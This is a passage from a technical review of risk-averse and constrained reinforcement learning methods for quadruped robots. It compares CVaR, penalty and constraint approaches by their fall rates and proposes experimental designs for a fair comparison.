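where $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the predicted return divided by its average, and $\mathrm{CV}_t$ is its average over a batch of states. Halfway through training, a coefficient of 2 gives $\beta = -0.04$, which is almost neutral, and a coefficient of 0.1 gives nearly −0.2. A wide predicted spread therefore makes training less risk-seeking, but never risk-averse. Because the formula uses a batch average, all states in the batch get the same level of caution.

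Dividing the standard deviation by the average return allows comparisons between early training, when returns are small, and later training, when they are large, but it does not distinguish falls from other causes of variation. This coefficient is 0.31 both for the fast walker and for the walker that never falls, whose returns are either 192.8 or 367.2. Adding a constant reward for staying up would lower the coefficient without changing how the robot walks.

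Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in 4,000 parallel simulations of 1,000 steps each and counted an episode as successful if the robot did not crash. The table shows the share of unsuccessful episodes as a fall rate, first averaged over a range of commanded speeds and then at 1 metre per second with a force of 10 newtons pulling down on each front leg.

| Training method | Falls without added force | Falls with added force |
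|---|---|---|
| Adaptive caution | 3.6% | 40% |
| Always risk-averse ($\beta = 0.2$) | 7.8% | 67% |
| Always neutral ($\beta = 0$) | 3.8% | 98% |
| Ordinary PPO | 3.8% | 97% |

Without the added force, the adaptive policy fell about as often as the neutral ones, and the risk-averse policy fell twice as often. A policy trained with a constant $\beta$ of −0.2 never learned to walk.

The adaptive method looks much better in the results with added force, but those results are very uncertain. Its success rate was 60%, with a reported margin of 42 percentage points, while the risk-averse policy's was 33%, with a margin of 27 points. The learning curves come from three training runs per method. If the margins are standard deviations over the same three runs, the two methods differ by about one standard error. The adaptive method's advantage over the neutral policies is more convincing.

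Caution also doesn't easily explain which methods fell least. The adaptive policy trained with settings between neutral and risk-seeking, yet it fell less than both the neutral and the risk-averse policies. Zhang and colleagues note that it tried a wider variety of commands during training, which may have prepared it for the extra load. They did not test a version that changed $\beta$ on a fixed schedule, regardless of the spread, so the experiment does not show whether the coefficient of variation contributed to the result.

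In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues pushed the robot for half a second every two seconds, with forces from 20 to 100 newtons. The coefficient of variation rose with each push and fell as the robot regained its balance. The predicted spread can therefore track instability within an episode, but this test does not show that a high value predicts a fall, because the robot recovered after these peaks. The value was also high at the start, while the robot was getting up onto its hind legs. They attribute this to the critic having seen few such states.

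A single policy made the physical Go2 stand up, walk, turn, push a cart, feel for obstacles and carry a load. These demonstrations show that the policy works outside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the physical robot fell, and they did not run the other policies on it for comparison.

### Measurements that would settle the question

For a direct test, researchers would run many trained policies, with their parameters fixed, from varied starting poses and with random pushes. They would record the return of every episode and, separately, whether the robot fell, when, and how hard. Running 600 policies for 10,000 episodes each would take 6 million episodes, which is realistic for a fast simulator. A policy that fell in 1% of its episodes would fall about 100 times, enough to estimate its fall rate to within about 10% of its value. For policies that fell less than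 once in 1,000 episodes, the researchers would need importance sampling.

Researchers should calculate the spread of each policy's returns from half of its episodes and its fall rate from the other half. If both came from the same episodes, a lucky batch with few falls would lower both numbers and make the connection look stronger than it is. Researchers could then pair policies with similar average returns and check how often the one with the wider spread also fell more. A result near 50% would mean that the spread didn't help choose between them.

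To be useful, the spread would also have to predict later falls better than a count of the falls in the first half. A more interesting test would leave out every episode with a fall and calculate the spread of returns in the rest. If policies with uneven returns in those episodes fell more often later, the spread would provide a warning even for policies that had not fallen in the first half.

The same policies could be used to test Rahn and colleagues' suggestion by comparing each policy's left-tail probability over 1,000 single updates with how often the unchanged policy falls when pushed. A strong correlation would justify using sensitivity to updates as a safety test for finished robots. Repeating the experiment with a larger fall penalty, and in HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode, would show how much the result depends on the reward.

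## Which approach reduces falls when they are compared?

Researchers have compared many of these methods, but few studies counted falls. Some measured how often a robot entered an area with noisy rewards, and others measured how often it exceeded a limit on speed or torque. A method that does well on either measure may not prevent falls.

### Benchmarks with noisy rewards

Researchers often test cautious methods by adding random noise to the reward in part of the environment and checking whether the policy avoids that part, as Luo and colleagues did with Gini deviation. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* does this in three tasks, including InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole. The reward is 1 point per step for up to 300 steps. Whenever the cart's position is above 0.01, the reward also includes noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of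 10 points.

The paper's method adds a second gradient to the CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$, and a critic can learn those quantiles from every episode, so the second gradient also uses the good episodes that the CVaR gradient discards. Over ten training runs on the pendulum, the combined method had high returns and mostly stayed out of the noisy area. The plain CVaR gradient also avoided the area but learned slowly. Two methods that spread the CVaR objective over the steps of an episode had high returns but did not avoid the area consistently. In the noisy version of Lunar Lander, only the combined method came close to always landing on the left, away from the noise.

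These are good results for optimising CVaR, but they are weak evidence about falls. Over 300 steps, the noise adds a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{300} \approx 173$ points to the return. A cart that balanced the pole perfectly in the noisy area would have a 20% CVaR of about $300 - 1.4 \times 173 \approx 58$. A cart that stayed on the quiet side and dropped the pole after 58 steps in every episode would have about the same CVaR.

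The team left out Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots used in earlier work. Both can run forwards or backwards, and some policies earned high returns by wandering near the starting point, so it was unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. The paper says that designing suitable tasks is a research problem in its own right.

Urpí, Curi and Krause came closer to measuring falls in 2021, when they trained policies from recorded data and randomly penalised large body angles. A robot that leans less probably falls less, although an upright robot can still trip and a fast runner may lean forward safely. Because the penalty is random, the experiment also tests how a policy responds to uncertainty. A risk-neutral learner would have the same reason to stay upright if the penalty were predictable and had the same average.

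### Limits on speed

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) used limits on rule violations and speed. It applied CVaR, which belongs to the family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents, to the cost of individual time steps instead of the total for an episode, and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. It also added noise to the robots' commands, with a standard deviation of 5% of the command range, to make the outcomes partly random.

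In the navigation tasks, a simple robot has to do things like reach a goal or push an object while obeying rules about where it may go. Each step that breaks a rule has a cost of 1, but breaking a rule doesn't end the episode or affect the robot's movement. The table compares the method with PPO trained without any limit.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
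|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The robots stopped breaking the rules, but they lost between 35% and 89% of the reward in three of the four tasks. Each figure is an average over ten episodes. A policy that broke a rule in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a violation.

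The comparison does not show that CVaR was responsible. PPO was not trained to avoid violations, so a limit on the average cost might have worked as well. Because the cost in these tasks is either 0 or 1, limiting its CVaR is equivalent to limiting the share of steps that break a rule, as it is for a fall indicator.

In the speed tasks, standard simulated robots such as Hopper had to move without exceeding a speed limit. After training, they moved more cautiously than robots trained with PPO. However, a speed limit is a poor substitute for a limit on falls, because it rules out running fast without falling but allows an immediate collapse.

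### Constrained algorithms on a quadruped

Ray and colleagues compared constrained methods in 2019 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Simpler methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier outperformed CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at every update. Later work on legged robots has mostly avoided CPO because of the computation it requires. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) found that the time for each CPO update grew in proportion to the number of constraints, and the paper's walking controllers had eleven.

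*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) compared five algorithms that need less computation. A simulated ANYmal C had to follow speed commands on flat ground while keeping every joint below 6 radians per second, with no violations allowed.

- P3O subtracts a fixed weight times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit. N-P3O is the team's version, which first puts the reward and cost advantages on the same scale.
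- PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier during training.
- N-IPO uses a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, again with rescaled advantages.
- CRPO improves the reward while the policy is within the limit and reduces the cost when it is not.
- FOCOPS works out an improved policy first, then fits the network to it.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Violations per episode | Reward |
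|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | – | 533 | 24.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 0.49 | 24.13 |
| P3O | 5 | 0.96 | 24.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 0.99 | 23.68 |
| N-IPO | 5 | 1.33 | 24.67 |
| CRPO | 5 | 0.96 | 22.28 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 15.82 | 22.65 |

N-P3O had the fewest violations, lost only about 3% of the reward and worked at the first setting. Other algorithms were much more sensitive to their settings. At its first two settings, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violations but a reward below 2, so those robots probably barely followed their commands. The same happened with FOCOPS at four of its five settings.

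The table has no row for an ordinary penalty, but P3O comes very close to being one. Its objective is

$$E[G] - \kappa \max\big(0,\; E[C] - d\big),$$

where $G$ is the return, $C$ the total cost, $d$ the limit and $\kappa$ the weight. The cost is never negative, so with $d = 0$ the second term is simply $\kappa E[C]$, an ordinary penalty of $\kappa$ points per violation. P3O still differs from a penalty in the reward because it learns the costs with a separate critic. As Lee, Schroth and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from 1 to 120, violations decreased from 61.8 to 0.96 per episode and the reward from 25.23 to 24.13. N-P3O reached 0.49 violations with $\kappa = 1$ and the same reward. When no violations are allowed, a well-chosen penalty can apparently do almost as well as the best constrained algorithm, and the main benefit of the rescaling is that a suitable weight is easier to find.

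Even with N-P3O, Lee, Schroth and colleagues noticed in some of their training that policies settled too early on poor behaviour when constraints were enforced, so they started with a low weight on the constraints and gradually raised it. Large fall penalties cause the same problem for exploration.

The team also tested different definitions of the cost. A cost of 1 for any violation led to 0.53 violations per episode, with an average excess of 1.02 over the speed limit. A cost that grew with the square of the excess led to 2.77 violations per episode, with an average excess of 0.64. A designer would face the same choice with falls, since a cost based on impact force might lead to more falls but gentler ones.

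A direct comparison between N-P3O and penalties in the reward used a physical quadruped with wheels on its legs. The robot drove over a 20-centimetre block at a commanded 1 metre per second. The N-P3O policy slowed down before the drop and exceeded the joint speed limit only in two short peaks. The policy trained with penalties sped up and exceeded the limits more often. When the robot stepped sideways at full speed, N-P3O again had fewer violations and followed the command slightly better, with an error of 0.276 metres per second compared with 0.296. The paper shows these violations only in graphs and does not report falls.

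*Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the published version of the study, extends the comparison to three robot models. It also concludes that constraints simplify training and reduce errors on physical robots, but it still focuses on physical limits such as joint limits.

### The effort of tuning penalties

Kim and colleagues recorded each round of tuning in two examples, one with penalties and one with constraints. At first, the robot's body touched the ground or itself too much, its feet slipped too much, and its gait was wrong. Body contact is the closest of these problems to a fall.

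| | Rounds of tuning | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slippage (m/s) | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Penalties and constraints both eliminated body contact, but they differed in the effort they required and in how they affected the other goals. The penalties interfered with one another. Too large a slippage penalty lowered the velocity reward to 0.78, and the gait penalty later increased slippage again. With constraints, the engineers added one limit per round and never had to revise an earlier one.

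The count of nine rounds to three probably overstates the constrained method's advantage. For body contact, the engineers tried penalties of 1, 100 and 10,000. The penalty of 100 reduced contact to 0.02, already within the 0.025 limit they set for the constraint, but they judged this too frequent and kept tuning. They also designed the constrained method themselves, and a different engineer might have chosen better penalties sooner.

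In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether the settings carried over to another robot. They tuned a controller with twelve reward terms for Raibo, their own quadruped, and used nearly the same settings to train ANYmal C, which weighs about twice as much. The ANYmal C controller followed commands poorly and bent the robot's joints far from their normal positions. When trained with constraints instead, ANYmal C walked about as well as Raibo. On Raibo, for which the team had carefully tuned the penalties, the two approaches had almost the same tracking error (0.359 with penalties and 0.367 with constraints) once both used the same kind of tracking reward.

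The constraints also worked on five other robots in simulation, including the two-legged Atlas. Body contact was at most 0.008 for all seven robots, well below the limit of 0.025. This suggests that few of them were lying on the ground, but body contact is not a fall rate, because a robot can fall briefly or touch something without falling.

### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, used a method between early termination and a penalty. Each violation reduces all the reward that the learner counts from that step onwards, by a fraction

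$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\!\Big(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the size of violation $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation of that kind, and $p_i$ is the largest reduction allowed. The robot itself continues, so the learner can practise recovering.

If $p_i = 0.25$ and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum excess, later reward is reduced by 12.5%. After ten such steps, only about 26% of it still counts ($0.875^{10} \approx 0.26$). The team set $p_i = 1$ for contact between the ground and the robot's body or knees, so the learner can lose all later reward, as it does when an episode ends at a fall.

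On simulated flat ground, CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for N-P3O. Plain early termination at any violation earned nothing, although it had worked in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid when the only violation was a fall. This controller had more than 60 limits, and an untrained robot nearly always exceeds at least one, so the learner never gets enough reward to improve.

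N-P3O looks much worse here than in the earlier study by Lee, Schroth and colleagues. An episode in the CaT study has about 500 steps, so 8% of steps is around 40 violations per episode, compared with 0.49 in the earlier study. The two studies used different robots and limits, and N-P3O was the preferred method in the earlier study but a competitor in the CaT study. Chane-Sane and colleagues also had to turn two of N-P3O's constraints into rewards to make it work at all.

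The Solo-12, a small quadruped, then attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. For each method, four trained policies each made ten attempts at each of four obstacles, for a total of 160 attempts. The version with a reward for following speed commands succeeded in 79.4% of attempts. The version that treated command-following as another constraint succeeded in 90.6%, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the reward version.

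Most of that difference comes from climbing the stairs sideways, where the first version succeeded 42.5% of the time and the second 85%. The first version often did not climb, which counts as a failure even though the robot stayed on its feet. The second version may therefore have had more falls as well as more successes. The team did not count falls or test an ordinary penalty.

### A bandit that chooses how cautious to be

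In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several policies with different levels of caution and let the robot choose among them while it walked. They trained each policy with a version of CPPO that estimates returns from short stretches of walking and limits how strongly very bad episodes can change the policy.

During training, the threshold for the CVaR of the return moves towards the policy's current value at risk. CVaR cannot exceed the value at risk, so once returns have levelled off, the policy's CVaR is normally below the threshold and the Lagrange multiplier rises to its maximum. From then on, the method effectively maximises the average return plus a fixed multiple of the CVaR. Like CPPO, it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

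To choose a policy, the robot uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a procedure for choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. For each policy $k$, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the average return,

$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v_k \ln(3/\delta)}{N_k}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{N_k},$$

and runs the policy with the highest one. Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the average and variance of the returns so far, $N_k$ is the number of trials, $R$ is the range of possible returns, and $\delta$ is a small number that decreases as trials accumulate. The last two terms shrink as the robot learns more about a policy, so it gradually settles on the one with the highest average.

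Zeng and Dixit trained policies at five CVaR levels from 5% to 75%, along with an ordinary PPO policy, and tested them in eight simulated conditions absent from training. The 5% policy had almost twice the average return and CVaR of PPO when commands were delayed or speed measurements drifted. It also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. The 25% policy did best with changed friction and outdated measurements. PPO did best on a slope and with changed motor gains, which set how strongly the motors correct position errors.

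In these tests, the team compared its method only with PPO. It compared its method with other CVaR methods only on average return under the training conditions. The team also measured returns instead of falls, and reset the robots every 100 steps. That is about two seconds at the physical robot's control rate, which is too short for some falls to develop.

The physical tests used a Unitree Go2 on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. A trial on the grass succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

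| Policy | Success, ramp | Reward per second, ramp | Success, grass | Reward per second, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% CVaR | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| 25% CVaR | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground, where PPO was the fastest. The paper reports 15 trials per policy and setting, but most of these percentages are impossible with that number, while all of them are possible with 20. With 20 trials, the gap between 85% and 55% on grass is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

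The ramp results also count falls together with other failures. The 5% policy was unable to climb in 30% of trials and failed in other ways in about 15%. The 25% policy failed mostly by drifting off the ramp. PPO failed in 70% of trials, and Zeng and Dixit say that it could lose its balance after unexpected contacts. The most cautious policy may therefore have fallen least on both surfaces, even though its success rate on the ramp was only second best.

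Over seven trials on each surface, the bandit converged to PPO on flat ground and to the 25% policy on the ramp, both within two minutes. On grass, it eliminated the 5% policy and chose the 25% policy 53% of the time and PPO 47% of the time. Based on the success rates in the table, this mixture would succeed about 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the 5% policy.

That result follows from the bandit's objective, which is to maximise average return. In the two-walkers example, it would eventually select the fast walker. While learning, it would also favour the fast walker for its uneven returns, which make the middle term of its estimate 2.3 times as large as the steady walker's after the same number of trials. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit does not account for the risk of running a policy or favour safer policies with lower rewards. A bandit that used a larger fall penalty,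 or the CVaR of the returns, might have chosen a different policy on grass.

The robot also has to try a policy to find out that it is bad. On the ramp, the bandit still chose PPO 54% of the time after 1,250 steps, although PPO failed there most often.

### Domain randomisation

More varied training might prevent the same falls without any risk measure. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator changes properties such as friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise between episodes, so a policy has to work across many versions of the robot and its surroundings. Zeng and Dixit trained all their policies on flat ground with only mild randomisation. A PPO policy trained on rough ground with delays and pushes might have done as well as the cautious policies.

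Risk aversion may partly make up for a lack of variety in training. The study's own results offer some support for this. PPO did best in the two conditions that the study describes as closest to training. The cautious policies had their largest advantage with delayed commands and drifting measurements, which training had not included.

The work on constraints also shows that a robot can walk well without a risk measure. Kim and colleagues randomised friction, delays, sensor noise and other properties, and trained on increasingly difficult terrain. Raibo and a second quadruped then walked outdoors over slippery slopes, leaves and loose planks. CaT also combined constraints with randomisation. Neither team trained policies without randomisation for comparison, so it is unclear how much randomisation contributed.

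In theory, randomisation can have the same effect as CVaR, since the 5% CVaR equals the average return when the worst outcomes are 20 times as common. Suppose the steady walker falls only on ice, and the designer raises the share of training episodes with ice from 1% to 20%. Maximising the average return would then penalise falls on ice as heavily as maximising the 5% CVaR would at 1%.

However, the designer has to know that ice is the problem, whereas CVaR gives more weight to whatever causes the worst returns during training. If no training episode includes ice, neither method prepares the robot for it.

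Very wide randomisation can also make CVaR less useful. If 10% of training episodes include a push that no gait can withstand, then all of the worst 5% may be falls that the policy cannot prevent, and the learner would get little information from them about avoidable falls. Kim and colleagues note that policies trained under very wide randomisation can also become too conservative, and Zeng and Dixit point out that choosing good ranges takes a lot of manual work.

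### How to compare the methods fairly

A fair test would use one robot, one basic reward and one definition of a fall, such as the torso touching the ground. Researchers would train the robot in four ways, each under both narrow and wide randomisation: with a fall penalty, with a penalty on variance or Gini deviation, with CVaR, and with a limit on the probability of falling. If the differences between methods disappeared under wide randomisation, varied training would better explain the success of cautious policies.

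Researchers should test the same number of settings, say 20, for each of the eight combinations. To avoid selecting a setting that prevents falls by making the robot stand still, they could first exclude any with an average speed below 0.8 metres per second at a commanded speed of 1, then choose the one with the fewest falls. They should also record how many settings each method needed to reach a target such as 2% falls, since easier tuning is the main claimed advantage of constraints. The final tests should use new random numbers and include some conditions outside both training ranges.

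Researchers need about 2,300 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fall rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 23,500 per policy to detect a difference between 0.1% and 0.2%. Both are feasible in simulators that run thousands of robots at once.

More test episodes cannot compensate for too few training runs. If fall rates vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two methods with ten runs each has a standard error of about 0.45 points, however many episodes are tested. Twenty settings and ten final runs for each combination would come to 240 runs. Training them on one graphics card would take 60 hours at the 15 minutes per policy that Zeng and Dixit needed on flat ground, or 2,400 hours at the ten hours per policy that Chane-Sane and colleagues needed for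 difficult terrain.

Researchers could then test the best policy from each method on a physical robot while an observer records falls, refusals and departures from the course separately. With twenty trials per policy, they could reliably detect only a difference as large as 30% versus 70%, so they would still need simulation to detect smaller ones.
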